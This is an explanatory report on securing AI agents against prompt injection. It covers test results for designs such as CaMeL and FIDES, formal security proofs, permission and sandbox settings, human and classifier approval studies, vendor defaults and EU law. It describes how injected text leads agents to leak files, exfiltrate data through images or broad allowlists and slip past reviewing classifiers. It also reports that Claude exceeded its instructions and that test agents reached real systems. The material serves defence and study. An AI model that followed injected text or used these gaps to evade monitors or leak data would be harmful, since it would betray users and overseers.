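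When the 11 successful attacks were repeated five times each, all 55 attempts failed, so an attack that works once may have succeeded largely by luck. Luck may also make the OpenClaw defences look more effective than they are, because Cheng and Tsao selected attacks that had succeeded once and did not report how often they would succeed again without a defence.

### Checking actions when the agent is already compromised

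Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, assumes that an attacker controls everything the agent proposes and asks how many harmful actions still reach the computer. In Jing's design, one component drafts an action, another checks it against fixed rules, a third carries it out and a fourth reviews the records. The term "separation of duties" comes from an old accounting principle that the person who requests a payment should not also approve it.

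Jing tested versions of the design on 313 cases, including 117 working attempts to disguise a dangerous command. With no checks, 98.3% of those attempts succeeded. Simple rules about the text of commands reduced this to 43.6%, and the full set of rules and checks reduced it to 30.8%. Adding the operating system's sandbox, which limits where a program can write, reduced it to 7.7%. Much of the protection therefore came from an ordinary security feature that isn't specific to language models.

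For comparison, Jing gave three language models the same instruction to seek approval before any dangerous action. The models permitted 89.8% to 100% of a smaller sample of disguised commands. These figures include cases where a model asked for approval, on the assumption that a compromised agent could approve its own request, so they would overstate the danger where a person decides whether to approve.

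The full design refused 6 of 54 ordinary tasks, or 11.1%. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 22%. All six refusals happened because the rules and the sandbox allowed the agent to use different folders, a mismatch a builder should be able to fix. The rule check uses no tokens because it doesn't involve a language model.

The tests also found four software mistakes that the design review had missed. One let an attacker change a file after it was approved but before it ran. Jing, an independent researcher, built both the system and the benchmark, so others need to confirm the exact rates. But the mistakes show that a sound design can still have faulty code.

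### What does "provable security" prove?

A proof can cover attacks nobody has thought of yet, which no benchmark can do. But it establishes only a stated property under stated assumptions. Shi and colleagues, for example, prove that Progent's permissions can't grow without approval. That doesn't prove that the initial permissions were right or that the approver will decide well.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) examines leaks of confidential data by comparing an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and rules but never obeys outside text. An agent is relatively secure if it has no leaks that the reference agent doesn't also have.

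Suppose Alice lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker gains nothing by injecting an instruction to send the calendar, because an honest request would get the same reply. But if an injected instruction makes the assistant send a password reset code, the assistant fails the test, because the reference agent would never reveal the code.

Let A(*s*, *x*) be what an outsider sees when the confidential data are *s* and the outsider sends the text *x*. Let R(*s*, *x*) be the same for the reference agent. In simplified form, the agent is relatively secure if, for any two possible values *s*₁ and *s*₂,

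A(*s*₁, *x*) ≠ A(*s*₂, *x*) for some *x* implies R(*s*₁, *y*) ≠ R(*s*₂, *y*) for some *y*.

Dongol's main theorem is about a rule called a fence. When the agent first reads outside text, the fence permanently removes every tool that injected text could call. Dongol proves that any plan is then relatively secure, whatever the outside text contains. Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the result. The table lists the theorem's main conditions.

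| Part | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|
| Policy | The fence covers every tool that injected text could call, and no later input restores one |
| Interpreter | It runs the plan exactly as written and checks every tool call and every reading of outside text |
| Tools | A refused call has no effect that an outsider can see, and a tool's reply brings in no outside text without a check |
| Other channels | Showing an answer has no effect that an outsider can see, and outsiders can't write to sources the agent trusts |
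| Model | Each injection causes a single call, and the times at which the model obeys do not depend on the confidential data |

Some of these assumptions have failed in real products. EchoLeak worked because showing an answer also loaded an image from the web, and the Gemini flaw began with an entry that an outsider added to a user's calendar.

The theorem also doesn't show that a secure design is useful. With a fence around the sending tool, the mail assistant could read Dana's mail but could no longer send her the file. The reference agent would lose the tool too, so the design would still count as secure. Dongol points out that even a system that refuses every call counts as secure, and that builders must test separately whether the agent can complete its tasks.

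Relative security can also permit leaks that most people would consider serious. Suppose an assistant should only tell an outsider whether a guessed password is correct, but injected text makes it send the password itself. With the reference agent, the outsider could already tell any two passwords apart by guessing one of them, so relative security allows this leak. Dongol defines a stricter version that rejects it.

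The proof doesn't cover some other dangers, including harmful actions that leak nothing, such as deleting files. It also doesn't apply when the model chooses each call as it goes, as in the ordinary agent loop many products use, because there is no fixed plan to compare with.

CaMeL's developers claim provable security, but Dongol says they argue from the design and don't give a formal proof. Dongol proved that a small two-model agent with similar labels is secure whatever its quarantined model does, but only because the agent never sends private data, even in a legitimate reply. Another example confirms that data can leak through which branch a plan takes, but Dongol modelled only CaMeL's normal mode, not the strict mode meant to prevent this.

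### Which tasks lose the most?

Hu and colleagues argue that earlier secure designs often lose too much usefulness to be practical for every task. The results for FIDES best show where these losses occur, because Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the agent must read outside data to decide what to do next.

| Group | Next step depends on data | Undefended agent | FIDES with its policy |
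|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 5.0% of tasks | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 42.9% | 93.3% | 47.6% |

FIDES lost about 46 percentage points in both banking and messaging, the two groups with the most tasks whose steps depend on the data. With a perfect model, it should be able to complete every task whose steps don't, which is 95% of the office tasks but only about 56% of the banking tasks.

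Most of the shortfall in office work therefore seems to come from GPT-4o making mistakes with variables, which a better model could avoid. With OpenAI's stronger o1 model, FIDES's lead over an ordinary agent under the same policy grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. In banking, FIDES was already close to what the restrictions allow, so a better model would help much less. To improve results there, the builder would have to let the planner see more, for example through the strictly limited answers that Costa and colleagues left out of their tests.

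On travel tasks, however, an ordinary agent under the same policy completed 73%, compared with 41% for FIDES. Many travel tools are safe to use after the agent has read outside text, as long as no confidential data leave, so hiding the text only made the work harder. A builder can avoid this loss by using the stricter design only where the tools need it.

The objection is strongest for work in which each step depends on what the agent has just read, such as debugging from a stranger's report. Without hints, the two-agent design fixed none of the 232 bugs. The objection is much weaker for tasks with a predictable order, especially with a capable model. CaMeL lost only 7 percentage points with o3. Most of the other tests also used models from 2024 and 2025, so losses caused by the models' own mistakes have probably shrunk since.

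The steps in the request about Dana follow a predictable order, so a design such as CaMeL or FIDES can support it securely with some extra computing. An action-open request such as "Do what Dana's mail asks", where the actions depend on what the mail says, is much harder to support securely.

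## How should permissions, defaults and approvals be set?

A company that buys a ready-made agent usually can't change how the agent plans its actions, but it can decide what the agent may access, what happens when no rule applies, and which actions need a person's approval. These settings limit the harm when a prompt injection succeeds. They are also useful alongside a design such as CaMeL, because a policy can be wrong and the code that enforces it can have bugs.

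### Three principles from 1975

In their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight design principles, three of which apply directly to the mail assistant.

Least privilege is hard to apply if a product asks for access only once, when the employee connects the mailbox, because it then has to ask for everything any later request might need.

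Under denial by default, which Saltzer and Schroeder called fail-safe defaults, the software refuses any access that no rule permits. They favored it because people notice access that was wrongly refused sooner than access that was wrongly allowed. If the company forgets to permit the contracts folder, Dana complains when a request fails. If it permits everything except the payroll folder and forgets a copy stored elsewhere, the assistant works normally, and nobody notices the mistake until the copy leaks.

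Complete mediation means checking permission for every access. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of reusing the result of an earlier check to save time. If the employee let the assistant send Dana a file on Monday, that approval should not cover a different file on Tuesday. The check also has to cover every path to the data, including background sessions, retries and tools from other suppliers.

### Settings for the request about Dana

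A developer could write the following template for requests that name a sender. The software would fill in Dana's name before opening any mail.

```text
anything not listed:  refuse
read_inbox:           sender = Dana, date = today
search_files:         folder = Dana's company, read only
send_mail:            to = Dana's address in the contact list,
                      one message, after approval
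credential:           expires after 10 minutes
network:              company mail server and file store
remote images:        never load
log:                  every call, allowed or refused
```

The expiry time limits what a thief can do with a stolen credential, but it doesn't slow down an injection that acts at once. The narrow scope matters more against that kind of injection. With this template, the assistant can't open the payroll, although it could still send Dana an internal note that somebody saved in her company's folder.

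The agent should not see the credential, because a token in the prompt can leak like any other text. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos describes two ways to keep it out of the prompt. In credential isolation, the agent writes a web request and a separate process adds the credential. A hijacked agent can still address that request to an attacker's server, which receives the credential. A sealed tool prevents this because the agent chooses only the tool and its parameters, and a separate program makes the call to a fixed address and returns the parsed answer.

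Sealed tools prevent the agent from trying unfamiliar services, and somebody has to define each tool. McKerchar suggests starting with the three to five most sensitive connections, such as payments and identity management. He found no single project that provides the whole arrangement. A hijacked agent can misuse a sealed tool without seeing the tool's credential, so the credential still needs a narrow scope.

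An assistant that runs code or opens unfamiliar files needs a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a program can reach. Anthropic argues that both limits are necessary. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send out the keys that log the user in to other machines. Without the file limit, the agent could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

A list of permitted destinations can still let data out if an entry is too broad. The network filter in Claude Code's sandbox decides by the requested site's name and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warns that permitting a broad domain such as github.com can open a route for stolen data. Superhuman made the same mistake when it approved docs.google.com. A strict list also prevents an agent from doing open-ended research, so McKerchar recommends logging the traffic first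 and then adding alerts for large uploads and newly registered domains. Until a company starts blocking traffic, however, it will learn about a leak only after the data have gone.

Output validation covers both tool calls and answers. The software checks the recipient's address against the contact list and refuses any address that isn't on it, however plausible it looks. It also removes remote images from answers and shows the full URL of every link. These checks can't establish whether an answer is true.

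The log should record each tool call's arguments and result, the user's request behind it, and the outside text already in the prompt. McKerchar would also log every change to the agent's memory as a security event. The agent must not be able to edit the log. The company also has to protect the log because it will contain some of the confidential data the agent handles.

### A threat model for the whole assistant

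The table extends these settings to the calendar, memory and outside tools that the assistant might also have. The second column lists the permissions that an attacker could misuse through text or code from each source.

| Source | Authority | Possible harm | Control | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's mail | Employee's file access and sending tool | A confidential file goes to an outsider | Credential for one folder and one recipient; approval before sending | The wrong file from that folder |
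| Attachment | Everything the program that opens it can reach | Hostile code steals credentials | Sandbox without credentials or network access | A flaw in the sandbox |
| Image address in an answer | Mail program that displays the answer | Private text leaves in the address | No remote images | The employee follows a bad link instead |
| Web page | Agent's web requests | Data go to the page's owner | List of permitted destinations | Permitted sites that outsiders can read |
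| Calendar invitation | Tool that creates events | Private appointments appear in a shared entry | New events stay private by default | False details in the assistant's answers |
| Note saved from old mail | Every later session | Old text influences a new task | Origin stored with the note; confirmation and logging | A false note that the employee confirms |
| Tool from another supplier | Data sent to it, plus the host's access if it runs locally | The supplier copies data or runs hostile code | Off until approved; its own sandbox; fixed version | Misuse of data the tool needs |

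Ordinary software can enforce most of these controls without judging anyone's intentions. But approving something before it is sent, confirming a saved note and approving a new tool all depend on a person paying attention.

### When does human approval help?

Only the employee knows whether this file was meant for Dana. Asking for approval is useful if the action is rare and hard to undo, and if the employee can recognise a mistake. To recognise one, the employee has to see the real action and its destination. "Allow the assistant to complete your request?" gives the employee nothing to check, whereas "Send payroll-2026.xlsx to dana@example.com, outside the company?" makes a mistake obvious.

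The software should build the approval question from the tool call. If the model writes the question, injected text could lead it to describe the payroll as the contract Dana requested. The employee should also be able to open the attachment before approving it, because an attacker may choose a harmless file name.

The approval must then apply to exactly that call. In tests, Jing found a flaw that let an attacker change a file after it was approved but before it ran. McKerchar recommends tying each approval to one request with a cryptographic key that the user unlocks with a fingerprint or face scan, so the agent can't imitate or reuse a click. This proves that the user approved the action, but not that they read it.

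Claude Code applies a similar rule to approvals that users type. If it has blocked a force push (a command that overwrites a shared project's history), telling it "you can force-push" doesn't lift the block, according to Anthropic. The user has to name the branch, and the permission normally covers only one action. Auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions, also enforces typed prohibitions such as "don't push", but these can disappear when the software compacts the conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a firm guarantee.

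Changes to an agent's own permissions deserve at least as much care as its individual actions. An injection that adds a tool or a network destination can affect every later session. McKerchar would let an agent propose such changes in a file, but would require a person to review the file before it takes effect.

### How carefully do people read the prompts?

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The figure was 93% in an earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users also reject 39% of Claude's plans, so they seem to read some of what they are asked to approve, though a rejection may only mean that they wanted a different plan.

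In a controlled study, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding exercise and altered one permission prompt in each session to show a clearly dangerous command. The vendor changed only the displayed text, so nothing harmful could run. The testers blocked the command in 13.6% of cases overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

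Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode's reviewing model, a classifier, which blocked 89% of them. The published counts are enough to reconstruct how the two overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier allowed (0.136 × 116) if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, but they caught six. The human check added very little here, possibly because the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognise.

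The study has limits. The testers worked in a special environment with none of their own data at stake, which may have made them less careful. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not for what, which could have made them more careful. Anthropic published the results to justify changing its own product's default. The prompts were for computer commands, and an employee may find it easier to spot a wrong recipient than a dangerous command. Still, testers caught only about one in six dangerous commands even in the early prompts, so asking less often would not be enough without clearer questions.

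Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence because users were not randomly assigned to manual approval or auto mode, so the two groups may have differed in experience or in the work they were doing. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

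### Can a classifier replace the person?

The classifier in auto mode receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls, so text in a web page can't reach it directly. It also doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could lead it to approve a call it should block. A separate check scans tool results and warns the agent about suspected injections.

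In an earlier test, Anthropic gave the classifier 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, and the classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, "Clean up the PR" is a request to tidy a proposed code change, but it doesn't authorise a force push. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

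An injection may also get several chances, because Claude Code returns to asking the user only after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If each harmful attempt independently had the study's 11% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of the first three passed would be 1 − 0.89³, or about 30%. A person who has just seen three blocks may be more alert than the testers were, but the study didn't test this.

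Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test injections specifically. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode. However, the average success rate was only 0.09% with the permission checks off, so the test is weak evidence of what the classifier adds. The attacks came from a fixed set tuned against an older Claude model. The difference was larger for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where 19.03% of the attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which OpenAI has since updated.

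A sensible setup for the mail assistant would block actions the task never needs, allow routine reading without a prompt, and require the employee's approval only for sending unusual messages. A classifier can review the actions in between. The employee would then be asked to approve sending an attachment to a new recipient, but not every reply to a colleague.

### What do vendors switch on by default?

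OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all ship some of these controls, but they leave different ones to the customer.

| Product | On by default | Customer must enable or set | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | General safeguards; plugins and apps off in Enterprise and Edu workspaces | Lockdown Mode; which apps and actions its users may have | Harmful text in cached pages and files; enabled apps |
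| Gemini agent in Chrome | Action review, site limits, address check, confirmations | No separate mode for these protections | Mistakes by the models that review actions |
| Claude Code on a user's machine | Auto mode in interactive sessions | Sandbox; limits on credential files | File tools, MCP servers and hooks, even with the sandbox on |
| Claude Code in Anthropic's cloud | Virtual machine, network list, GitHub token kept outside | Any additional restrictions | Data that can leave through permitted destinations |

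OpenAI launched Lockdown Mode on 13 February 2026 for several organisational ChatGPT plans. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the company extended it to personal accounts in June. The mode is optional, and OpenAI says most users don't need it. It mainly closes channels that could carry data out. With it on, ChatGPT reads stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request outside OpenAI's network. The mode also turns off deep research, agent mode and file downloads, and restricts images in answers.

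With Lockdown Mode on, injected text can still reach the model and distort its answers. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting also doesn't affect Codex's network access or automatically turn off every app in a workspace that administrators manage. OpenAI advises those administrators to allow actions that write data, even in trusted apps, only if they can confirm that an attacker won't see the result. The leak through Gemini's calendar entries shows how written data can reach an attacker. Outside Lockdown Mode, OpenAI labels some network features "Elevated Risk", which informs users but leaves the decision to them.

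*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes protections that Google built into the browser's agent. One model reads web pages and proposes each action. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, receives only a description of the proposed action, not the raw page, and can veto the action if it doesn't serve the user's goal. A hostile page might still influence the critic through the details of the proposed action.

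Chrome also limits the agent to websites relevant to the task. The full design keeps one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. Google first shipped a simpler version that tracked only the second list. Fixed rules restrict web addresses written by the model to known public ones, and require confirmation before the agent opens certain banking or medical sites. Confirmation before a purchase or message is less certain, since Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause".

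In August 2026, auto mode became Claude Code's default on four of Anthropic's plans. Anthropic now lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code on every plan, with some exceptions. For example, sessions start with manual approval in organisations that have settings for protected health data. Runs without a user present also start in manual mode, where the software denies any call that needs approval unless the developer has provided a way to approve it.

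Many users had already weakened the manual prompts. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 5% of users of the terminal version had allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Auto mode ignores these broad allow rules while it is running, so it checks commands that would otherwise run unchecked.

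The sandbox, by contrast, is off by default. When it is on, it covers shell commands but not Claude's file tools, MCP servers or hooks, so it falls short of complete mediation. Anthropic also documents that the sandbox fails open by default, meaning that Claude Code runs commands without it if it can't start. Auto mode instead fails closed, denying an action if Anthropic's server returns no verdict. A company that wants the sandbox to be a firm boundary has to turn it on, make Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start, and turn off the option to retry failed commands outside it. To cover everything, the company can run all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine.

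Builders also have to verify that the isolation works. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that, in 2026, agents in their own tests reached real companies' systems. In Claude Code, a test command that the user types directly may give a misleading answer, because such commands usually run outside the sandbox. Anthropic therefore tells users to have Claude run the test.

### Have mainstream agents adopted CaMeL or the two-model design?

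In May 2026, McKerchar claimed that no mainstream agent framework had adopted either design and that no version of CaMeL was ready for commercial use. He named Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI. His employer sells some of the network and device monitoring he recommends in the meantime, but his claim is specific enough to check.

Chrome is the closest thing to a counterexample, although it wasn't on his list. Five months earlier, Parker had written that both designs partly inspired Chrome's User Alignment Critic. But in the two-model design, the model that chooses actions never reads outside text, whereas in Chrome the model that reads the pages also proposes the actions, and the isolated model can only approve or reject them. Chrome's limits on websites restrict where data can go, but they don't attach a source and permitted readers to each value, as CaMeL does.

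The classifier in Claude Code has a similar role. It evaluates actions without seeing tool results, while the main model still reads those results and selects the next action. McKerchar's claim was therefore still true of Claude Code in November 2026, if adoption means using the complete design. For the other four products, the claim relies on his own survey. At least one smaller vendor, C1, has gone further with its looser version of the two-model design.

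Chrome and Claude Code both apply part of the idea by letting a model that doesn't read the outside text veto actions. The veto catches actions that don't fit the request, but it is less effective when the harmful action looks like what the user wanted. For example, if Dana's mail leads the assistant to attach the wrong file, a reviewer that sees only the request and the proposed message may find nothing unusual.

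## What do standards and laws ask of the builders?

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode is also optional. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has argued since 2023 that manufacturers should do more of the work of securing their products. Most published guidance is voluntary. The European Union also has binding laws, but they cover different products and apply from different dates, and the two most relevant don't mention prompt injection by name.

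### What CISA asks of manufacturers

CISA and nine other agencies set out three principles in *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023): manufacturers should take ownership of their customers' security outcomes, be open and accountable about flaws, and make security a responsibility of senior management.

CISA wants products to be secure out of the box, with logging and strong login methods at no extra cost. The 2023 guidance also suggests replacing hardening guides, which list the protections a customer should switch on, with loosening guides, which explain the risks of switching them off. A mail assistant built this way would arrive with remote images blocked, access limited to one folder at a time and logging switched on. An employer could still let it search every folder, but would first read in the loosening guide what data instructions in a stranger's email might then reach.

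More than 200 manufacturers have signed CISA's voluntary pledge, with limited results so far. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) describes the agency's August 2026 review of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. About 41.5% of these flaws belonged to types that have been on a list of the most dangerous weaknesses nearly every year since 2019. The article criticises the review for not explaining why years of pledges have achieved so little, or how to overcome vendors' resistance to accepting a responsibility that could imply legal liability.

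CISA also encourages buyers to make security a condition of the contract, for example by asking which classes of flaw a vendor has eliminated. A buyer of the mail assistant could usefully ask whether an outsider's email can determine who receives an attachment, and which software outside the model prevents it. A large employer can insist on an answer, but a small business may have to accept the standard terms.

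### Did better defaults end SQL injection?

SQL injection is the usual precedent for eliminating a whole class of flaw. David C credits better defaults with making it rare in websites. But it ranks second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from third the year before. MITRE is the US non-profit that maintains the CWE, a standard classification of software weaknesses.

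The two claims are about different things. MITRE ranks weaknesses by how common and severe they are in newly published CVE records, 39,080 of them in this edition. These records mostly describe flaws in software that many customers use, so a flaw in one company's own website usually doesn't appear. SQL injection can therefore be rare among websites and still common among new flaws in published software.

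The ranking is also weak evidence that the problem is getting worse. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) reports almost 1,000 more records of SQL injection than the previous edition, but the total number of records also rose, and MITRE changed how it counts some weaknesses. SQL injection accounts for only 4 of MITRE's count of 123 known-exploited flaws across the 25 types, compared with 20 for operating-system command injection.

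Developers still release software with new SQL injection flaws nearly 30 years after the first ones, even though parameterised queries fix the problem completely. Better defaults protect the people who use them, but a developer can always build a query without parameters. Prompt injection is harder to prevent because no complete fix exists to make the default. The SQL precedent does support building partial protections, such as refusing unlisted tool calls, into shared frameworks.

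### ETSI's baseline for AI security

The European standards organisation ETSI published a technical specification, TS 104 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, in April 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*, the specification has 13 principles, which expand into 72 more detailed ones covering a system's life from design to disposal. The European Norm EN 304 223 succeeded it in December.

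Four of the 13 principles belong to the design stage. They cover staff awareness of AI threats, designing for security as well as performance, assessing threats, and keeping people responsible for the system. Several of the detailed requirements bear directly on the mail assistant:

- Developers must design the system to withstand hostile and unexpected input.
- The system may have only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and somebody must assess the risk of each.
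- Developers must manage the risk from functions that the product doesn't need.
- If developers find a threat they can't resolve, they must tell the organisations that operate the system, which must tell their users.

The last requirement suits prompt injection, which no developer can currently resolve. A company selling the mail assistant would have to tell employers that an email might influence which file the assistant sends, since a general warning that AI can make mistakes would hardly be enough. The employers would have to tell their staff.

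The ETSI standard does not prescribe an architecture, so one company could claim that a classifier makes its assistant withstand hostile input, and another could claim this for a design like CaMeL. Its "developer" role can include both the company that trained the model and the company that built the product, so the two have to divide much of the work between themselves.

The "must" requirements in ETSI's standard apply only to companies that choose to follow it or whose customers require it by contract. A national catalogue entry for the standard lists no related directive or regulation. Following the standard may help a company show that it took reasonable care, but doesn't by itself establish compliance with EU law.

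### Advice on adopting agents

On 1 May 2026, cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published more specific advice in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They recommend never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, and using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. One of their examples of excessive permissions is an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

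The agencies' advice on design is mainly for developers, and their advice on deployment and operation is for vendors and the organisations that run agents. Developers should define explicit control flows and separate agents with different functions. Vendors and operators should make the agent stop and ask a person when it is uncertain, and should check authorisation at every request. The designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

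Much of this guidance agrees with the designs that have done well in tests. For example, the agencies suggest separate roles for an orchestrator, a reader and an actuator, which resembles the division between reading and acting that Cheng and Tsao tested in OpenClaw. But the guidance also lists injection filters and instruction hierarchies without ranking them against structural controls, so a company could adopt the easier items and leave the model's permissions unchanged.

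A strict reading of the agencies' advice rules out the original mail assistant, because it can open confidential files and send them outside the company. An employer could come much closer to following the advice by limiting the assistant to files already approved for a particular customer. The guidance includes a disclaimer that it is not legal advice, so an employer does not break the law merely by ignoring it.

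OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, gives developers two lists of risks. Its 2025 list for language-model applications puts prompt injection first and includes "excessive agency", which covers tools the product doesn't need, permissions that are too broad, and actions that should have required approval. Its 2026 list for agentic applications starts with attacks that change an agent's goal, followed by misuse of tools and misuse of identity or privileges, and also covers poisoned memory.

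A team could use these lists to check that its threat model hasn't missed a whole type of attack. But the lists don't set a pass mark, and a product may have a control for every item without any of them working well. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that OWASP's language-model list may not fully cover attacks unique to agents.

### Which products does the Cyber Resilience Act cover?

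The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, turns some of this advice into law. It covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network and are supplied commercially in the EU, except in a few sectors with their own rules, such as medical devices. Whether a language-model product falls under the Act depends partly on how the customer receives it.

| Form of the mail assistant | Covered by the Act? |
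|---|---|
| Installed app or browser extension | Yes |
| Cloud service that the app's maker designed and the app needs | Yes, as part of the app |
| Service that customers reach only through a website | Generally no, unless it supports a covered product |
| Assistant that an employer builds only for its own staff | Generally no, because nobody places it on the market |
| Open-source agent supplied outside any commercial activity | No |

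Builders can therefore have different legal duties for two assistants with the same model and tools. The NIS2 Directive, a separate EU cybersecurity law, covers many larger cloud providers, but it regulates how they manage risk as organisations and does not set design requirements for each product.

The Act's reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026, including for products already on the market. If a manufacturer learns that an attacker is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A severe security incident triggers similar duties. When researchers find and report a flaw in good faith, as they did with EchoLeak, that does not count as active exploitation.

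The design duties apply from 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then are exempt unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them. Manufacturers must assess the product's risks, ship it with secure default settings, protect data from unauthorised access and limit the product's attack surface. They must also reduce the impact of incidents, record relevant activity and provide security updates. Least privilege, blocked remote images and an action log would help the mail assistant's manufacturer meet these duties.

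The Act requires products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, where the risk assessment makes this applicable. This requirement is difficult to apply to prompt injection. If susceptibility to it counts as such a vulnerability, hardly any agent that reads outside mail could comply. A more workable reading is that the vulnerability is a route from injected text to harm, such as an unrestricted sending tool. Under that reading, a manufacturer could sell a model that is susceptible to prompt injection as long as the surrounding software contains the effects, but the Act does not settle which reading is correct.

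### When does the AI Act apply?

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets a cybersecurity requirement, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk. These systems must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The article lists several attacks, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. Prompt injection isn't on the list, but the general wording seems broad enough to include it.

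The recruitment system in David C's example would be high-risk because the Act lists software for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The provider would have to protect it against hidden text in CVs, because such text is an attempt to alter the system's output. An assistant that finds contracts and sends them to customers would not normally be high-risk.

The same mail assistant can move into the high-risk category if its purpose changes. Suppose an employer adds an instruction in the assistant's settings to read applicants' emails and rank them. If the supplier never intended this use, the employer may take on the duties of a provider, including those for cybersecurity.

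These duties were to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the AI Omnibus, which came into force in July. Recruitment tools and the other listed uses now have until 2 December 2027. High-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as machinery, has until 2 August 2028. If both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act cover a product, meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements can also satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act.

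### Who is responsible for the mail assistant?

The table covers a case where one company trained the model, another sells the assistant as an installed app, and an employer uses it in the EU.

| Party | What the guidance asks | What EU law may require |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train and test the model against injection; disclose threats it can't resolve | Documentation for companies that build on a general-purpose model; adversarial testing of the most capable models |
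| Product company | Limit tools and permissions; set safe defaults; keep logs | Secure design, updates and reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act; Article 15 if the product is high-risk |
| Customer | Choose low-risk tasks; restrict access; monitor the agent | Security of personal data; human oversight and log-keeping if the system is high-risk |

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires the customer, here the employer, to protect personal data with measures appropriate to the risk, whether or not it uses AI. If Dana's mail led the assistant to send her the payroll, the employer would normally have 72 hours after learning of the leak to notify the data protection authority. The product company, which usually processes the data on the employer's behalf, would have to inform the employer without undue delay. If the product company learned that somebody was deliberately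 exploiting the flaw, it would also have 24 hours to send the early warning under the Cyber Resilience Act.

It's much less clear who was at fault. The model followed the injected text, the product let the call through, and the employer gave the assistant access to the payroll. None of these documents sets an acceptable attack success rate for a model or specifies how much a product company may rely on the model developer's tests. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence over components from other companies, but it's uncertain how far this duty extends to a general-purpose model that another company hosts and can update at any time.

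Each task should go to the party that can perform it. The model developer can't know which customers may read a contract, and the employer can't change how the product assembles its prompt. The product company has to build the check on outgoing files, while the employer has to supply accurate permissions for it. The parties could record this division in their agreements, though a small employer may have little influence over the terms.

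### Should the law require particular designs?

The main argument against mandatory design rules is that the methods are immature. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". A regulator that required a particular design would have little basis for deciding whether a company had implemented it well. It also couldn't easily predict how much less useful the design would make a product. With CaMeL, the loss varied widely from one model to another.

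A rule could also keep a technique in use after researchers have broken it. If lawmakers had required spotlighting when Microsoft published it in 2024, companies would still have had to use it after Nasr and colleagues broke it in 2025. Some would probably have treated the legal minimum as enough.

Cost is another objection, because much of the work is the same however many customers a company has. If writing policies and assessing a product costs €50,000, that is €50 per customer for a company with 1,000 customers, but 5 cents for one with a million. Strict rules could therefore favour the largest vendors. The Cyber Resilience Act exempts small companies from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, but they still have to meet its design requirements.

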